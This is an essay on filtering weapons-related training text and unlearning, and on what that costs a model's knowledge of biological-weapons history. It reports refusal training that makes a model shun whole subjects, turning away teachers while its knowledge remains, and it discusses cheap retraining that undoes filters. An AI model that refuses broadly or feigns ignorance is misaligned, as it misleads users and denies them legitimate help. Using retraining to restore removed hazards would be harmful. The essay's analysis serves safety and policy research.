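Researchers asked several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model about 1,200 questions from the WMDP biology test. Before unlearning, 1.85% of the model's responses were refusals or statements of uncertainty. After RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal processing of the unwanted text, the model had lost most of the knowledge, but such responses made up only 1.36% of the total.

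The team's method, ReVa, adds a short round of training after RMU. It pushes the model's internal state on forgotten subjects toward its state when it says it doesn't know something. The share of questions on which the model declined or expressed doubt rose to 60.86%, but fell to 45.42% when the researchers asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. In a test with five rounds of questions, the share fell from 64% to 25%. Developers therefore seem able to train a model to be honest about forgotten knowledge, but the effect often doesn't last through mild questioning.

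The refusal counts do not separate a model that lacks knowledge from one that withholds it, because the software only looked for phrases such as "I don't know" and "I can't answer". Gu and colleagues' results also come from unlearning, and a model that never saw the material in pretraining may behave differently. It might invent less, or it might fill the gap with whatever related text survived the filter.

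One of the team's comparison methods illustrates a third possibility, refusing the whole subject. The team had a language model write questions about biological weapons based on biomedical papers, then trained on those questions paired with stock refusals such as "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism." Those topics include Sverdlovsk, Nixon's renunciation and the convention, so a model that thoroughly learned to refuse them would turn away teachers and treaty negotiators as well as people trying to make weapons.

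Such a refusal can also mislead people about what knowledge the model contains. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the refusal rate from about 6% to 15%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the knowledge was still there. This was a baseline in an academic experiment, so it isn't evidence that any company trains its chatbots this way. It does show how easily training data can make a model avoid a whole subject when the developer is concerned about a particular kind of help.

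### Scores that would hardly move

Developers usually check for side effects with general benchmarks, but scores on these barely change when a model loses a narrow subject. In the experiment with ReVa, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.6% on the WMDP biology questions but only from 58.5% to 57.6% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If 20 of them touched on the history of biological weapons, which is probably generous, and a filter reduced accuracy on those from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score would fall by

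20 × 0.35 ÷ 14,000 = 0.0005

or a twentieth of a percentage point. The other general tests that O'Brien and colleagues used are even less suited to finding such a loss. PIQA is about how everyday objects behave, LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks it to choose a sensible continuation of an ordinary scene. The team itself warns that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

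A model's MMLU score can stay almost the same even when its behaviour changes seriously. When Gu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the stock refusals, its MMLU score fell by about one point, but its score for following instructions dropped from 99% to 27%.

### A test with 200 questions

The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, in filtered and unfiltered versions, so historians could measure the loss directly without training anything. About 200 questions would make a useful start:

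- 50 on what happened in past programs and attacks, such as who ended the American program and when;
- 50 on the convention, including what it bans, how members can complain and why it has no inspectors;
- 50 on how historians know what they know, such as which evidence settled the argument over Sverdlovsk;
- 50 on disputed or false official claims, with the false claim as one of the wrong answers.

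Specialists would write and check the questions, leaving out operational detail. They should also write equally difficult questions on nuclear arms control for comparison, because the filtered models might be slightly better or worse at history in general. The models have not been trained as chatbots, so researchers should have them rate each possible answer separately instead of holding a conversation.

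The fourth group could show whether a model repeats disinformation where filtering has removed accurate accounts. With four choices, a model choosing at random should pick the official falsehood in about a third of its wrong answers. If the filtered model picked it in half of its wrong answers and the unfiltered model did not, that would be evidence that filtering had removed corrections but left the falsehood in the training text.

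Two hundred questions would be enough to find a large loss. If *d* is the difference in accuracy between the two models, *q* the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[(*q* − *d*²) ÷ *n*]

Suppose the unfiltered model answers 50% of the questions correctly, the filtered model answers 40% correctly, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the loss is about 2.5 to 17.5 points. For a single group of 50 questions, the margin would be about 15 points either way, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

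The unfiltered model may know too little for the test to work. It is small, and its developers stopped training once it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. If it scores near the 25% expected from guessing on the historical questions, the filtered model can't do much worse, and the test wouldn't show how filtering affects larger models. Researchers should include plenty of well-known events rather than keep only the questions that the unfiltered model gets right. Some of those right answers would be lucky guesses, so the filtered model would appear to have lost knowledge that neither model had.

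A second round could test honesty. Researchers would give both models the same brief training in answering harmless questions and in saying "I don't know" when they can't answer. The models would then answer the historical questions in their own words. Historians who didn't know which model was which would sort the replies into correct answers, "I don't know" replies, refusals to discuss the subject, made-up answers, and repeated official falsehoods. A filtered model that mostly said "I don't know" would be far less worrying than one that made things up, even if both got the same number of answers right.

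### Looking it up instead

A defender of filtering can reply that a model doesn't need to contain this knowledge. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered well when researchers supplied the relevant text, so a search tool could fetch the 1994 study or a history of the convention when needed. This reply is strong for professional users, because negotiators and analysts have search tools and libraries and should check the documents whatever a model tells them.

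The argument that search can replace removed text is weaker for a student who runs an open-weight model offline. Even a model with a search tool has to detect when a search is needed, and one that confidently repeats the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak may not run one. Some safeguards would also make retrieved text harder to use. Circuit breaking, for example, made models resist questions on hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer, and it might also make it harder for them to read a history of Sverdlovsk.

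Finally, the model has to evaluate the sources it finds. A search for the outbreak could return the Tass article, the 1988 Soviet presentation, Yeltsin's interview, the *Science* paper and General Yevstigneyev's theory of sabotage. Choosing among them takes background knowledge of who had access to the city, who had reason to lie and who later changed their minds. Much of that is in the histories a filter might have removed. Newer models are better at comparing documents, and the decisive evidence is now public, which it wasn't in the 1980s. But official denials that come with autopsy data and scientific experts can be persuasive, as they were to Meselson in 1988.

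## Ways to decide what to keep

A developer worried about weapons text has options between deleting every history and keeping them all. Much of the harm described above comes from applying the same rules to histories and laboratory manuals, and some policies avoid most of that harm.

| Policy | Who decides | What the general model still learns | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Nobody, as far as training text goes | Histories and operational detail alike | False negatives |
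| Remove the topic | Whoever writes the list of topics or blocked words | Scraps in texts about other subjects | False positives |
| Remove documents with operational detail | Whoever labels the classifier's examples and sets its threshold | The histories that the classifier passes | False positives, especially long books |
| Remove only the passages | The same people, judging smaller pieces of text | Nearly all of every history | False negatives, when a fragment survives |
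| Replace documents with vetted summaries | The specialists who write and approve the summaries | One agreed version of each event | False positives, meaning whatever the summary omits |
| Let approved users retrieve them | The developer, and whoever approves the users | Little or nothing from the restricted texts | False positives for everyone without approval |

If a developer keeps everything, only refusals, monitoring and account bans can prevent misuse, so this policy suits only a company that runs the model on its own servers. The marking method that Lee and colleagues propose is a variant of this policy, since the model still learns the hazardous sentences. Removing the whole topic is the easiest kind of filtering because a list of words is enough, but it deletes accounts of Nixon's renunciation along with the technical reports of the program he ended.

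Vetted summaries make most sense for documents that a developer can't keep in any other form. Specialists would read a risky document and write down what happened and why, leaving out the laboratory detail. This is feasible for histories, though not for web text in general. At four documents a day, one person would need about a year to summarize 1,000 histories. But models learn rarely repeated facts poorly, so the developer would have to repeat each summary in many wordings, and the model would then learn one approved version of each event very well. That version could be wrong. In 1988 a careful panel might have approved the tainted-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk, which Meselson found plausible at the time.

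O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten documents to training text and got poor results, but the documents were deliberately false, so the results aren't evidence against using accurate summaries. They suspect the model didn't form a coherent set of beliefs because they rewrote the documents one at a time. Summaries that different people wrote separately could have the same problem.

A developer can give approved users restricted text through retrieval or give them a different model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model at a reasonable cost by training the filtered one on the removed material instead of starting from scratch.

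In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a single network that can run with or without much of its specialised knowledge of sensitive subjects. They added a small module to the main network for each subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the main network only about half the time, so much of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. With the module switched off, the model does about as badly at virology as one trained on filtered text. The team tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using one training run instead of five.

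Restricted access suits technical reports better than histories. A virologist or an arms inspector can apply for approval, but a schoolteacher preparing a lesson probably won't bother, and neither will someone who has just read the false claim that the American army created AIDS.

### Five hundred words in a long book

Suppose a history of 100,000 words contains a 500-word passage of operational detail. A filter that deletes the whole book would discard 99,500 harmless words. A filter that deletes only the flagged chunk, at the chunk size the O'Brien classifier reads, would remove about 6% of the book, provided the passage fell within one chunk.

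A filter that classifies each word can do better. Suppose it hides 90% of the operational words and 2% of the harmless ones, or 450 and 1,990 words respectively. Although 82% of the hidden words are harmless, the model still trains on 98% of the harmless text.

The drawback is that 50 operational words remain. Nobody could use them if they are scattered fragments, but they may matter more than the 450 that the filter hid if they include the one step that was hard to work out. A developer therefore can't judge such a filter only by the percentage of words it catches.

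### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested this kind of filter. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

A classifier marked each token as medical or not. One version of the method, *loss masking*, left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other, *removal*, did not train the model to predict them either, and replaced each one with a placeholder in the input. Both versions kept the rest of the document.

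After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When the team deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology but held up in other subjects. For open-ended health questions, the paper gives two figures for the drop in correct answers, tenfold and up to twentyfold.

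Filtering tokens also made the knowledge harder to restore. To retrain the largest model, an attacker needed roughly nine times as much medical text after token filtering as after document filtering.

The team then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. In a separate test, filtered models had trouble distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, two subjects within the removed field. If a developer removed weapons histories together with weapons instructions, the model might have similar trouble distinguishing a question about Sverdlovsk from a request for help making a weapon.

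There were too many tokens to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates another model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as references to health information. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a classifier on these labels that needed much less compute. Its output differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens. When the team deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective.

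### Why histories are harder than medicine

Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, but weapons histories and weapons instructions share many words. A careless token filter could hide every mention of a disease's name, so the model would learn that something killed people in Sverdlovsk but not that it was anthrax.

The labelling method might not carry over either. A model plausibly has an internal feature for health information, but it may have none for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that small models may lack suitable features in harder subjects. They also found that a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences worked only slightly worse, so specialists could label sentences in a sample of histories instead.

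They also suggest that a developer with a poor classifier can set it to remove far too much, because a large enough model will still learn most of the harmless subjects from the text that is left. This is plausible for biology, which fills millions of pages, but riskier for histories. The history of Biopreparat depends on far fewer good sources, and if the classifier removes those, a model can't learn it from pages about other subjects.

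The experiment also didn't test whether a model can follow a long argument with parts blanked out, and a filtered history would contain such arguments. The largest model was small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages a filter misses. They think filtering with classifiers is hard to get right when information has both good and harmful uses, but still safer than relying on the protections developers now add after pretraining.

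### Judging a passage in context

A classifier that Anthropic built to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons with its Claude models illustrates why context matters. Anthropic worked on it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The agency's staff spent a year testing the models and supplied a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let the company use it. They also checked the classifier's scores on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

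That result is less conclusive than it sounds. Overall, 96.2% of the labels were correct, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false positives among 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%.

The classifier produced false positives on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Anthropic then summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, and the extra context allowed it to correctly identify these as harmless.

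The nuclear classifier sorts conversations rather than training text, but histories are likely to cause the same kind of mistake because they also discuss weapons without explaining how to make them. A developer could send each flagged passage to a second check along with the rest of its chapter, the title and the type of publication. This should save many passages that merely contain alarming words, but the check should still exclude usable instructions, which help a weapon-maker as much in a scholarly book as in a manual.

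### Four questions

A developer could combine these policies by asking four questions about each text, in this order:

1. **Does it hold operational detail?** If not, keep all of it, however alarming the vocabulary.
2. **Is that detail hard to find elsewhere?** If a beginner could find and understand it in a few minutes, keep the text, because removing it would hardly reduce uplift. A copy in an archive doesn't count as easy to find.
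3. **Does the history need it?** If readers couldn't understand what happened without it, have specialists write a summary that gives the conclusion but not the method, and put the original in a restricted collection.
4. **Can it be cut out?** If so, cut it and keep the rest. If not, leave the document out of the general model and let approved users retrieve it.

Software can make an initial attempt at the first question, with people checking samples of what it keeps and removes. The others need people who know the literature, ideally biosecurity specialists for the second and historians for the third.

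A news chronology nearly always passes at the first question, so the developer keeps it.

Most of a memoir can also be kept. But a former weapons scientist might include a paragraph on how a laboratory solved a technical problem. That information may be hard to find elsewhere, since the scientist may be the only person who has written about it. However, readers can follow the scientist's career and regrets without that paragraph, and it is easy to cut.

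A court judgment normally needs no changes. If an attached expert statement contains operational detail, the developer can drop the attachment and keep the judgment, which still records what the court decided about intent and guilt.

An inquiry into a failure is the hardest of these types to sort. The developer should keep the inquiry's findings on missed warnings and bad management, but not a technical diagnosis of the fault. The developer can cut the diagnosis if it is confined to one chapter, but a vetted summary is better if it runs through the whole report.

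The declassified technical report meets almost none of the criteria for keeping a document. It is mostly operational detail, few people know where to find it, and cutting out the detail would leave almost nothing. Historians mainly need to know that it exists, who wrote it and when. The general model can learn that much from a catalogue entry with a neutral description, and approved researchers can retrieve the report itself.

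A filter for weapons vocabulary will also flag some novels, even though they aren't historical accounts. Novelists usually make the science up or keep it vague, so the developer keeps these books. If a novelist researched a method closely and describes it accurately, the developer should treat that passage like the one in the memoir.

This procedure judges texts one at a time, so developers would still have to test whether the finished model can combine harmless statements into a dangerous one. It also does not reduce attention hazard, though removing histories would do little to reduce it either.

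### When nobody can recall the model

Some texts will remain doubtful after all four questions. A company that runs its own model can keep a doubtful text and add protections later, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded. The best argument for removing too much from an open-weight model's training text is that a dangerous passage will have influenced all of those copies, whereas the developer can restore a wrongly removed history when it trains the next model.

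Developers can also make a model worse at predicting the text they filter out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this for medical text by adjusting the weights at intervals during pretraining. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If developers mistakenly included histories in the text to suppress, this method would presumably damage the model's historical knowledge more than filtering would.

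Researchers disagree about how much protection removing data gives. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving such proteins. But retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. The team estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the O'Brien filter for less than $100.

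O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good text may become the main obstacle for an attacker, because specialists would have to collect it. That is a reason to remove obscure technical documents, which are hard to collect, but it gives little reason to remove histories, which anyone can get from a library or bookshop. A person with the skill to retrain a model could restore the histories with some books and a little computing time, while a student running the model offline would lose them. For an open-weight model, then, the developer should remove doubtful technical documents and keep doubtful narrative histories.

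### Who chooses the history

Any policy that removes some accounts gives somebody power over what a model learns about the past. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are equally useful for censorship. A keyword filter can remove a historical event, and a filter that uses a language model can remove a point of view. They cite reporting that Chinese AI companies filter training text and compile lists of politically sensitive words. Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the text available in that script reflects government control.

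Those examples are about politics, but safety could easily be an excuse for removing a weapons history. A government embarrassed by a past program could ask developers to remove the whole subject as dangerous, and a developer might agree without looking closely. Even without bad intent, a few engineers who know little about the Cold War could decide what millions of users can learn about it from a chatbot. In either case, users would notice only that the model answers poorly.

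Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that such fears are exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models outright and because courts restrain the state in democracies. But they point out that in the United States, the constitutional right to free speech may partly protect a company that manipulates its own model. They want safety research to continue, and they recommend giving independent auditors access to data and methods, developing standard tests for suppressed information, and keeping enough competing models for users to have a real choice.

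Competition would help here only if developers filtered differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related training text among its priorities. Sharing a filter would save small developers a lot of work and let specialists concentrate on checking it properly. However, if the filter wrongly removed a historical account, every model trained with it would have the same gap, and users couldn't find the gap by comparing models. A shared filter therefore needs more outside review than a private one.

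### Disclosure and expert review

Existing disclosure rules mainly cover the text that developers used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that California passed a training-data transparency law, AB 2013, in 2024, and that the European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training data for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum these summaries should contain.

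Disputes over copyright have led to stricter proposals. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyright-protected work used in training, and a proposed American law that would make developers publish a record of their training data. With an itemised list, a historian could check whether a model was trained on a particular book. But a missing title might mean only that the developer never had a copy. The list would also omit most American government reports and hearings, which have no copyright in the United States.

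AI companies have become less open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new criteria and assessed several companies for the first time. But training data was among the areas where companies were most secretive, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's results page, describes the same weakness in the two earlier editions. Bengio and colleagues warn that this secrecy makes it harder for researchers and auditors to assess how training data affects a model's safety.

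Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a working example of expert review. Government specialists supplied the criteria and checked the results without revealing their secrets, and Anthropic didn't have to share user data with them. A panel for weapons histories could work similarly, but it should include historians as well as biologists, because a biologist can recognise a dangerous passage but may not notice that a filter has removed the only good account of an arms-control negotiation.

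The panel could examine a random sample of the histories that the filter kept and removed. The developer could then publish:

- which policy it applied to each type of account;
- how many histories of each type it removed;
- what share of those removals the panel considered wrong;
- how an author or archive can ask for a review of a particular work.

None of this would identify a blocked word or a dangerous passage, and the National Archives' published counts of withdrawn records are a precedent.
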